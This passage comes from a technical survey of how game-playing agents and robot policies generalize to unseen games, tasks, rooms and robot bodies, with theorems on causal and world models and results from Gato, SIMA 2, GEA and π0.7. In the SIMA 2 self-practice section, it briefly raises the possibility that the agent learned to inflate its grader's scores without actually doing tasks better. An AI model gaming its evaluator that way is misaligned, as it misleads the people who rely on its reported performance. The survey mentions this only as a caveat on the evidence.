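This can happen even in a familiar domain, because the policy's own actions cause distribution shift. In a new domain, ε is likely to be higher from the first step, and the arm has more ways to reach states unlike those in its training data. A short demonstration in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform on a long job there.

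The quadratic figure is a worst case, and a policy that can recover from mistakes, such as by picking up a fallen cup, will do much better. Ross and Bagnell propose training over several episodes in which control shifts gradually from the expert to the learned policy, so that the data come to include situations that the policy's own actions lead to. Their two algorithms have stronger guarantees and performed better in a racing game and in Mario Bros. π0.7's training data, which include failures and recordings of earlier models performing tasks, may help for the same reason, at least with mistakes that resemble the recorded ones.

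### Why the best policy may have to gather information

The robot in the lever room can observe the lamp and both levers, so by the usual definition nothing is hidden from it, but it lacks a fact about how this room works. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training makes even a fully observed problem partly hidden in this way.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or use a picture of a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the map because the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and it should peek if it would read fewer than 95% of new maps correctly.

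Peeking is the best strategy for a robot that can't tell which reading of the map is correct, even though in any single zoo a robot that could read the map would do better by using it. This is a problem for standard training methods, which look for the policy with the highest reward in the training environments. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily worse in a new environment than one that allows for the uncertainty.

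To make this exact, let D be everything the agent has learned in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given D, that the world works in the way M. Each test episode is then like a game that begins by drawing a world M from P(M | D) without revealing which one it drew. The policy's expected test score is

J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [ J_M(π) ]

where J_M(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in world M. Ghosh and colleagues call this game an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of acting on incomplete information, and "epistemic" means that the gap lies in the agent's knowledge and not in its sensors. The best policy for such a game generally needs a memory, because whatever has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which world it is in. In the lever room, the first pull supplies all the evidence the robot needs.

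One experiment tested the idea on pictures of clothing. The agent had to keep guessing a picture's label until it got it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned one fixed guess for each picture and repeated it forever if it was wrong. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and another worked down the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better than DQN on new ones because they used the fact that a guess had failed, even though they were no better at recognising clothes.

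Ghosh and colleagues then tested LEEP, a practical method, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels for each. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalises disagreement between them, and combines them so that any action at least one policy is likely to take remains available. On new levels it beat PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from. These were new levels of familiar games, so the experiment gives little evidence about performance on a game missing from training altogether. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that four policies are a crude stand-in for all the worlds that fit the data.

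Gathering information has risks that the lever example leaves out. If a wrong pull jammed the machine, the robot would be back to an average of five balls, and a robot arm can't learn to hold a wine glass by dropping it. The agent also needs some idea of which worlds are possible, because the equation for J(π) gives the true test score only if P(M | D) is sensible. In an entirely unfamiliar domain, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the player has to discover the rules, the agent may not even have a list of possible worlds.

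Policies that imitate people face a further difficulty, because a demonstrator who already knows which lever works pulls it, and the recordings then contain no experimenting to copy. Memory can also be a problem. After about six seconds, π0.7's stored frames would show no sign of a failed pull unless it had left a visible trace.

### Robustness to many shifts requires a causal model

A robot that had practised under lamps of many colours would have evidence about whether colour matters. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the much more general result that any agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

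In their set-up, the environment is a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A shift is an intervention that changes one or more variables, for example by fixing a value or moving every object ten centimetres to the left. Shifts can also be mixed, meaning that an intervention happens with a certain probability. The agent makes one decision based on what it observes, and a known utility function scores the result.

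Suppose an agent has zero regret under every mixture of such interventions. Then, for almost all decision tasks, an outsider could reconstruct the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes, just by watching how the agent's decisions change from shift to shift. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

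Decisions can reveal this much because the points at which they change carry information. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. Suppose the doctor must label everyone in a ward either high risk or low risk, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The best label is then "high risk" if more than half the patients have the disease.

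1. Imagine curing a growing share of the patients in an untreated ward. The doctor's label flips when 3/8 of them have been cured. At that point (1 − 3/8) · p = ½, so the disease rate p without treatment is 0.8.
2. Now imagine giving the treatment to a growing share of such patients. The label flips when 60% of them have had it. At that point 0.6 · q + 0.4 · 0.8 = ½, so the disease rate q with treatment is 0.3.

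Two flips are enough to show that the treatment lowers the disease rate from 80% to 30%. A doctor who got the flips wrong would give bad labels in some wards, so the good record depends on having this causal knowledge in some form. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends this intuition by arguing that the agent has to account for the direct causes of its utility, then the causes of those causes, and so on up the network.

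The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with an unannounced shift requires at least as much knowledge. The theorem also makes a more restrictive assumption, that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This holds for a doctor who only assesses risk, but not for a robot that moves plates. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, including ones that make a series of decisions with incomplete observations.

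Richens and Everitt note that one kind of novelty, a change to the set of variables, is not naturally an intervention. Adding a sensor or an extra joint to a robot seems to be a change of this kind.

The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with the shifts and derives what the agent must have learned, so it doesn't show that large models will generalise. A companion theorem shows that, conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under any such shift. Neither theorem shows that training on a given dataset will produce that model. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn the causal model, and so can't generalise, if the training data don't determine it. For instance, data that show only how often two things occur together usually can't show which causes which. The green-lamp data are an extreme case, because the colour never varied.

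### Competence at long tasks requires a world model

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a policy trained only to choose actions, as Gato was, needs a model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its world, whether or not its designers intended it to.

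By a world model they mean an approximation to P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such series. The agent must achieve every goal of depth n with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ measures how far it falls short. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

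|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose one push closes a certain drawer 70% of the time, and the policy has a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button L and then make 100 pushes of which at most k close the drawer, or press button R and then make 100 pushes of which more than k close it. A competent policy chooses the likelier option, so it should press R if k is 20 and L if k is 90. The choice changes near k = 70, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The procedure doesn't require looking inside the network, and the proof needs only a small set of such goals, not every goal of that depth.

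For an event with probability 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 must encode that probability to within about 0.11 if its goals have depth 51, and to within about 0.03 if they have depth 501. But if a plate slips 1% of the time, the bound at depth 51 allows an error of about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while having learned almost nothing about rare accidents.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal and reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also ran the extraction on agents in a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer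 goals.

The assumptions are strict. The world must have a finite number of states and rules that don't change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so no damage is permanent. The agent must also observe everything, and its policy must involve no randomness. Two papers from 2026 relax the last two assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random policies as long as δ is below ½. At ½, a policy could choose between the two branches at random, and its choice would reveal nothing. The result also holds for an agent that can't observe the full state, and even for one that observes nothing. The goals have no time limit, so such an agent can act at random until it has made all its attempts. It needs knowledge of the world only to choose the first button. Cifuentes warns that the result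 might fail if speed mattered, and that it does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. Success for a deployed robot usually depends on the true state, but the robot's training may reward only what its cameras can detect.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, which is closer to how developers measure real policies. This weaker requirement gives a weaker estimate, whose error bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average regret and doesn't shrink with longer goals. Nayebi also proves that when an agent's observations are incomplete, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions, such as "the left lever worked" and "the left lever failed". Even a perfect model of this kind doesn't generally settle counterfactual questions,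 such as whether a plate that slipped would have stayed put in a firmer grip.

The world model in these theorems describes the environment in which the agent is already competent. A policy that can reach many different goals in one kitchen must encode how that kitchen works, which in principle could support tasks there that it was never trained on. The theorem does not show that the policy uses this information to plan, or that the information is correct for another kitchen. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Two environments can have the same transition probabilities even though X causes Y in one and Y causes X in the other. This difference does not affect any goal in the original environment, but it matters as soon as somebody intervenes on X.

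They also expect that an agent that can't learn an accurate model in advance will have to do some of its learning while it acts. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test. The robot in the green room can meet every goal anyone has set it and still represent nothing about what a red lamp does.

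## Experiments that withhold a game or software domain from training

The theorems do not establish how much real domains have in common. Researchers can measure this by training a policy on all but one domain in a collection and testing it on that one. Games suit the experiment because they take little compute to run and thousands exist.

A score on the withheld game means little by itself. Suppose a policy trained on nine games completes 30% of the tasks in a tenth. Researchers usually compare it with two other policies:

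- A specialist trains only on the tenth game. If it completes 33% of the tasks, the other nine games were worth nearly as much as data from the game itself.
- A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. Researchers give this network and the generalist the same small set of demonstrations from the tenth game and fine-tune both for equally long. Any difference then comes from the generalist's earlier training.

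For n demonstrations, the from-scratch comparison measures

transfer(n) = score(trained on the other games, then on n demonstrations) − score(trained only on the same n demonstrations)

Transfer is positive if the earlier training helped and negative if it hurt. At n = 0, the untrained network presses buttons at random, so almost any sensible behaviour counts as positive transfer. This makes the specialist the more useful comparison.

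A new game is a harder test than new levels of a familiar one because it can change the goal and what the buttons do, as well as the graphics (*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey).

### Gato's four withheld tasks

Reed and colleagues kept all data for four tasks out of Gato's training. Gato's short context couldn't hold enough of a demonstration to teach it a new task, so they fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations, which means none of the results are zero-shot. They used a version with 364 million weights to save computing time.

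"A Generalist Agent" compares networks fine-tuned from four starting points: pretraining on all of Gato's data, pretraining only on data from the test task's domain, pretraining only on images and text, and no pretraining.

| Withheld task | Did all the data beat same-domain data? | Did images and text alone beat no pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging up a pole on a cart) | Yes | No difference |
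| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Yes, by a little | No, they did harm |
| Collecting apples in DM Lab, a set of 3D worlds | No, same-domain data nearly reached the maximum score | Yes |
| Boxing on the Atari | No benefit | No benefit |

The cartpole and assembly policies receive no images, which may be why captioned photographs didn't help them. DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so knowledge from photographs could carry over. In boxing, the network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, even though Gato's training data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

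A test on a real robot arm showed a much larger benefit. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The team spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, using block shapes absent from the earlier data. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of trials, while a policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in 1 of 200, or 0.5%. The from-scratch policy usually moved towards the right block but failed to complete a stable stack. Gato had already seen thousands of successful stacks by the same arm, so this is strong evidence that a motor skill carries over to a new goal within a domain. It provides little evidence on whether training on Atari or image captions helped.

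### SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA plays 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and follows short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) tests versions trained on every environment but one. These agents did nearly as well on the game left out of their training, on average, as specialists trained only on that game, according to Google DeepMind (2024). A version trained on all the environments beat the specialists by an average of 67%, so training on other games helped even when data from the target game were available.

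However, part of the network that processes images had already trained on data from all the withheld games except Goat Simulator 3. The specialists were also weak players, so nearly matching one did not mean playing well. Even when trained on everything, SIMA completed only 34% of the tasks in one game, while people completed 60%.

For *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) rebuilt the agent around Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which it fine-tuned on gameplay and then trained with reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA and 71% for people, but these tasks were in games from the training data. The withheld games were ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, in which the team tested the agent on 50 kinds of task.

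SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, the first SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object. In Minecraft, it could complete only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 succeeded at least once at 26 of the 50 kinds.

For comparison, the team tested experienced gamers who had never played either game. On their first attempts at a subset of the tasks, they succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The SIMA Team concludes that its agent's initial ability is approaching a newcomer's, but warns against comparing the scores too directly. People tended to run out of time, while SIMA 2 tended to search in the wrong places. People also learned the controls and layout within two or three tasks, so the researchers could count only their early attempts. SIMA 2 has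 a short memory and would need further training to improve in the same way.

SIMA 2's gameplay data did not include Minecraft, but Gemini's training data presumably includes a great deal of text about it from the internet. ASKA is a better test of an unfamiliar game because it only became available in June 2024, though it still involves gathering wood, using menus and building shelters, much like the games SIMA 2 trained on. The team also tested SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions, which is encouraging, but the team did not report a success rate.

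Before fine-tuning on gameplay, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training environments. The SIMA Team infers that large-scale training on language and images does not by itself produce skilled action. That inference looks too broad given GPT-6 Astra's results with a simulated robot, though the tasks and the interface were different.

SIMA 2 could also practise in ASKA without human demonstrations, although ASKA was then no longer a withheld game. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter, and eventually on all of them. The same kind of grader supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from SIMA 2 learning to raise its scores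 without doing the tasks better. A separate trial, in which a person gave the instructions, provides better evidence. The practised agent built a shelter within an hour, and the original agent did not get that far.

### Which skills carry over to a new game

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, break down what transfers in more detail. They collected 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, choosing videos that show the player's controller on screen so that software could read the button presses. They trained a policy on every game except one, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning data with the same amount of compute.

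The experiment withheld two games from pretraining. Averaged across different amounts of fine-tuning data, pretraining raised the completion rate by 10% in a roguelike viewed from above at an angle and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. The pretraining videos contained many more games like the role-playing game than like the roguelike. With 30 hours of fine-tuning data, the gains in the role-playing game were 52% for combat, 25% for moving around, and 5% for tasks built on mechanics specific to that game.

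These gains are relative, so a 52% gain could mean completing about 61% of tasks instead of 40%, or about 6% instead of 4%. The pattern is still informative. The policy had learned to dodge and attack from hundreds of other games, but it had few chances to learn a mechanic that only one game has.

Scores on unseen games can also overstate how well an agent would do in ordinary use. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes another agent trained on many games, reports near-human or better results on most of a set of unfamiliar browser games, but the scores for the agent and for GPT-5 are the best of five runs. An agent that wins 30% of the time would win at least one of five runs about 83% of the time.

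### What other domains contribute

Apple's Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) covers a wider range of domains, including robot arms, navigation, video games and Android apps. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model of images and text on 2.2 million successful episodes. They report strong generalization to "unseen tasks", but every benchmark they used also supplied training data, so none of them tests GEA on a withheld domain. The new element was usually the position of an object, the house, the background or the wording of the instruction. GEA succeeded 90% of the time on CALVIN, a set of simulated tabletop jobs, with a new background and new instructions, and 82.5% of the time when picking up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses.

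GEA is more useful here for its comparison between training on all the domains and training on the target domain alone. The team trained small versions of the model both ways, and also trained a version without the web pretraining.

| Success rate (%) | Picking up objects | CALVIN | Procgen games | Android apps | BabyAI grid worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining, all domains | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
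| Web pretraining, target domain only | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| No web pretraining | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

(The Procgen column gives the share of an expert's score, and the Android column the share of single steps that match a recorded correct one.)

Data from other domains helped everywhere, but only the gain on CALVIN, a robot-arm benchmark, is clearly larger than chance variation. Robot arms dominate the training data. When Szot and colleagues trained the small all-domain model three times with different random seeds, its score on picking up objects ranged from 46.5% to 53.0%. That 6.5-point range is wider than the 2.5 points that the other domains added. Web pretraining helped far more than data from the other control domains. In Procgen, the model reached the full 24.5% with only the image-processing part of the network pretrained.

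The team also trained the small model on every pair of five domains. Adding a second domain improved performance a lot on Procgen and CALVIN, but often reduced it on BabyAI and picking up objects. Training on all domains at once still gave slightly better results in all five, so harm from adding a single domain doesn't predict harm from a broad mixture.

The full GEA then went through reinforcement learning in three of its domains:

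| | Picking up objects | Procgen | Household planning | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.5 | 36.1 | 15.5 | 69.5 |
| After | 82.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 70.5 |

GEA improved greatly in the domains where it practised but hardly at all elsewhere. The gains extend to new houses and new game levels, so practice improved generalization within each domain. Improving at Procgen made GEA worse at Atari, although both are collections of simple 2D games and GEA kept seeing Atari recordings during this stage. Its Atari score fell from 40.3 to 32.7, on a scale where 100 is a human player's score.

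Practice probably helped in the three domains because expert recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. In a separate experiment with the small model, reinforcement learning in the simulator raised success at picking up objects from 57% to 83%. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts and reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts both lowered the success rate. Reinforcement learning that started from the image-and-text model, without the demonstrations, never reached the success rate achieved with them.

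### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models

Researchers have argued about the same two training methods in language models, where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses worked answers as demonstrations and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards correct answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) argue that RL generalizes better. They trained models on a task and then changed its rules or appearance.

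One task was to navigate city streets by following written directions. The model trained with absolute directions, such as north and east, and then had to use relative ones, such as left and right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The pattern was the same when the visual appearance changed. For models trained on New York routes and tested in other cities, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 11.1%.

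A model whose score falls to 1.3% may still have the skill but be ignoring the new instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found evidence for this in an arithmetic card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Supervised models scored near zero when the instructions changed. The paper also tested them in "fake" environments, which gave the new instructions but still judged success by the old rules. On Sokoban, the models scored about as well there as in training, and one of them did so on the card game too. These models were still playing by the old rules and ignoring the new instructions. Training with varied instructions largely fixed this, which suggests that the problem came from training data in which the instructions never changed.

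*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. In its simplified model, reinforcement learning generalizes to any new mixture of the solution methods, and supervised fine-tuning does too if each needed method was common enough in its training data. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage because it explores and learns a more even spread of methods, including ones that are rare in the demonstrations.

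The difference also shows up in robot control. In simulated tests described in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), a supervised policy kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object that was already in its gripper. The policy trained by reinforcement learning lifted the object and completed the task. It had also learned to recover from failed grasps, because it had encountered a wider range of positions during training than the demonstrations covered.

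These tests all change something within a task the model has practised, so they don't measure whether skill carries over to another subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical training data, reinforcement learning generalized well across domains, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged the model's general abilities.

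SIMA 2 provides a test in the opposite direction, from games to mathematics. These are its changes relative to the original Gemini model's scores:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |

The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but losing a quarter of a mathematics score seems more than minor, especially as the training data included ordinary Gemini data meant to prevent it. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the mathematics score but made the other two scores worse. Together with GEA's losses on Atari, this is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning reliably preserves skills it doesn't train.

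### Domains unlike all the training ones

Positive transfer in these experiments occurs mostly in domains that share a skill or visual features with the training data, such as combat in another action game, stacking with the same robot arm, or moving through natural-looking scenes. Transfer is weak for mechanics unique to one game. It can be negative when the images look very different, as in boxing, or when further training concentrates on other domains.

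Withholding one game at a time can't show how a policy performs on games very unlike those in the collection, because the withheld game comes from the same collection. If researchers had picked their games at random from a larger pool, the average score on withheld games would estimate the score on another game from that pool, but not on a game from a different pool. About 35% of the hours in NitroGen's dataset are from action role-playing games and 18% from platformers, and removing one action game would leave hundreds of others to train on. Magne and colleagues warn that the policy may not generalize to strategy or simulation games, which need more planning and often a keyboard.

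The number of withheld domains is also small. NitroGen's comparison and SIMA 2's main test each use two games. Running thousands of episodes in each game gives precise scores for those games, but it still tests the agent on only two unfamiliar games. An agent that would fail badly in 30% of new games would still have a 49% chance of not failing badly in either of two randomly chosen games.

A harder test would withhold a whole family of games or apps, such as every strategy game or every app with a spreadsheet, and report how the score changes as the remaining training data become less similar to that family. The SIMA Team took a small step toward this with interactive scenes generated by the model Genie 3. After SIMA 2 trained further in urban scenes only, its scores rose on most tasks in natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom. But SIMA 2 could already move around in both kinds of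 scene before this training, and the controls stayed the same.

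## Robot experiments with new tasks and new bodies

Robot developers can withhold a task, a robot, or only a specific combination of the two from training. Most of the well-known results come from withholding combinations, which is usually the easier test.

### Pooling data from 22 kinds of robot

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration of 21 institutions, was one large early attempt to share skills between robots. The team combined 60 existing datasets into one collection of more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. They then trained two existing network designs on data from nine robot arms and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. Both networks output seven numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening. The team aligned these numbers only roughly across robots, so the same command could move two robots in quite different ways.

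The collaboration ran 3,600 trials on six robots. The most informative trials tested a Google robot on tasks whose objects and skills were missing from that robot's own dataset but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different arm, the WidowX. RT-2, whose only robot data came from the Google robot, succeeded in 27.3% of trials, and RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data, succeeded in 75.8%. When the team left Bridge out of the pool, success fell to 42.8%. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on the one dataset that contained the skills, which is good evidence that the skills transferred from one robot to another.

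Pooling didn't help everywhere. RT-2 and RT-2-X did about equally well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings (62% and 61%). RT-1-X, a small network with 35 million weights, beat the laboratories' own methods on four of five small datasets. But on the Google robot's large dataset it reached only 73%, while the same network trained on that dataset alone reached 92%. All the test robots also appeared in the training data, and O'Neill and colleagues say they did not study generalization to new robots.

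### Unfamiliar rooms and reversed habits

Physical Intelligence ran all the π0.7 tests itself, and Ai and colleagues don't state the number of trials for most of them. To test whether π0.7 could follow instructions in new places, the company took robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It set up 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in sequence, for jobs such as tidying things away, using the furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 carried out a much larger share of the instructions correctly than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

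These tests used rooms that were absent from the training data, but the data could still have contained similar instructions. The team therefore also wrote deliberately odd requests, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". All three models could follow ordinary requests like "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than the other two on the odd requests, and generated subgoal images improved its results further.

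The company also tested the models on two jobs that reverse a pattern in the training data. One was clearing the table backwards, with a point for each of seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of rubbish. The other was moving food from the microwave to the fridge. The older models struggled with both jobs, and π0.7 did significantly better. Most of the movements, such as picking up a plate or opening a fridge, are common in the training data. The results are therefore good evidence that π0.7 follows its instructions, but weaker evidence that it can make movements it wasn't trained on.

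### Tasks without any collected data

The company then tested π0.7 on short tasks for which it had collected no data. The robot pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a ruler and a pair of headphones with a cloth, and spun a desk fan. π0.7 could do these tasks from a written instruction alone, and did about equally well with subgoal images. Each task needs only a few movements, and pushing, scooping and wiping may well occur elsewhere in the data with other objects.

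Longer tasks, which can take up to five minutes, were too hard for the robot to do from a single instruction, so a person coached it by naming each step as it worked. Toasting a bagel, for example, has seven scored steps: opening the toaster oven, putting the bagel in, closing the oven, turning the knob, fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet, taking the toast out and putting it on the plate. Coaching was much less effective with π0.5 and π0.6 because they often failed to follow the spoken instructions.

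After the company trained a high-level policy on the coach's instructions, the robot did about as well alone on five tasks as it had with the coach. Nobody had to steer the arms through the task, which is usually the slow and expensive part of teaching a robot. But the robot working alone is no longer zero-shot, because its high-level policy was trained on instructions for the same task.

### Moving a task to another robot

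π0.7's tests with different bodies all withheld a pairing. The company had data for each task from at least one other robot, and compared the three models on the robot that had none:

| Task | Robots with data for the task | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | All three models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack, nesting food containers | Two large UR5e arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 did badly |
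| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Mostly small two-armed robots | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier than the small robot's arms. They also stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so a way of gripping cloth that works well for the small robot can be awkward for them.

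For the shirt task, the company also tested people. It recruited ten operators from the most experienced 2% of its staff, who had spent an average of about 375 hours steering robots by remote control. All knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, and they got no practice. Each made three attempts, starting with a shirt spread flat on the table. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned full marks, which required three folds close to the intended lines and the top score for the finished shape.

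The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. On progress scores, which give credit for partly finished attempts, the operators were further ahead, with 90.9% against 85.6%. Thirty attempts are too few to separate the two success rates: a person or robot that succeeds in 24 of 30 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the count or the averaging must differ slightly from the published description.)

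The operators were also new to the UR5e arms, which Ai and colleagues found generally harder to steer by remote control than the small robot. Some of the operators' mistakes probably came from the controls, which π0.7 doesn't use. The operators would presumably have improved with a day's practice, whereas π0.7's weights were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a practised operator. It does show that a robot with no laundry data of its own can fold a shirt most of the time, which is impressive for a task that needs several precise grips in a row.

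Across the tests, Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on unseen tasks or pairings, so the robot fails at least twice as often on the unseen ones. The gap matters more when a job has several parts. If each part succeeds or fails independently, a robot with a 90% success rate on each part finishes five in a row 59% of the time, while a robot with a 70% rate does so 17% of the time.

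### Similar tests on other robots

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, ran a similar test at the company Horizon Robotics with two robots, the Piper and the Piper-X. The training data included all five test tasks on the Piper, but only other tasks on the Piper-X. HoloBrain-0.5 averaged 63.28% progress on the five test tasks with the Piper-X. Two Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, reached 27.64% and 17.44% after further training on Piper demonstrations.

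The average covers scores from 91.5% for putting objects in a basket to 38.1% for putting an object in a bag. Partial credit makes some of the scores hard to interpret. When placing a phone on a stand, a robot that positions the stand and picks up the phone gets 60% even if the phone never reaches the stand. HoloBrain-0.5 averaged 42.5% on this task. Closing a laptop is the easiest result to interpret because each attempt got either full credit or none. HoloBrain-0.5 scored 53.3%, π0 26.7% and π0.5 13.3%. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of trials, but these figures would fit 8, 4 and 2 successes in 15.

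One likely reason for the gap is that HoloBrain-0.5 receives a description of the robot's joints and how they connect. The Piper and the Piper-X have the same cameras and the same number of joint readings, so the format of the inputs doesn't show which robot a policy is controlling. Without a description of the joints, a policy may send the Piper-X movements that suit the Piper.

HoloBrain-0.5's pretraining included no data from the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, so Lin and colleagues collected G1 demonstrations and fine-tuned the model on them. It then averaged 70.24% progress on three tasks, against 11.00% for π0.5 with the same demonstrations. This is a strong result for fine-tuning, but it does not show how HoloBrain-0.5 would have performed on the G1 without the demonstrations.

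*Being-H0.5* (2026), a paper by the BeingBeyond team, covers bodies that differ much more, from a small arm with a simple gripper to humanoids with multi-fingered hands. Its main tests used five robots and ten tasks, and the operators who scored them did not know which model was in control. Each model had 20 trials per starting layout by default. But the models had trained on demonstrations of these tasks, so the main results do not measure performance on unseen pairings.

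The team also tested the Adam-U, a humanoid upper body, on tasks that only other robots had demonstrated, such as turning over a parcel to scan it, putting things in a drawer and stacking blocks. The robot attempted the right steps in a sensible order, but its movements were less precise than on familiar tasks. *Being-H0.5* reports only a "non-zero success rate", which could mean a single success, and gives no figure or number of trials. The paper's introduction describes the result as transfer to "unseen robot morphologies", although the training data included the Adam-U doing other tasks.

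Transfer seems to get harder as the robots' bodies become less alike, as it did between the rows of π0.7's table. But the companies used different tasks and scoring rules, so we can't combine their results into a single curve.

### Robot arms generated at random

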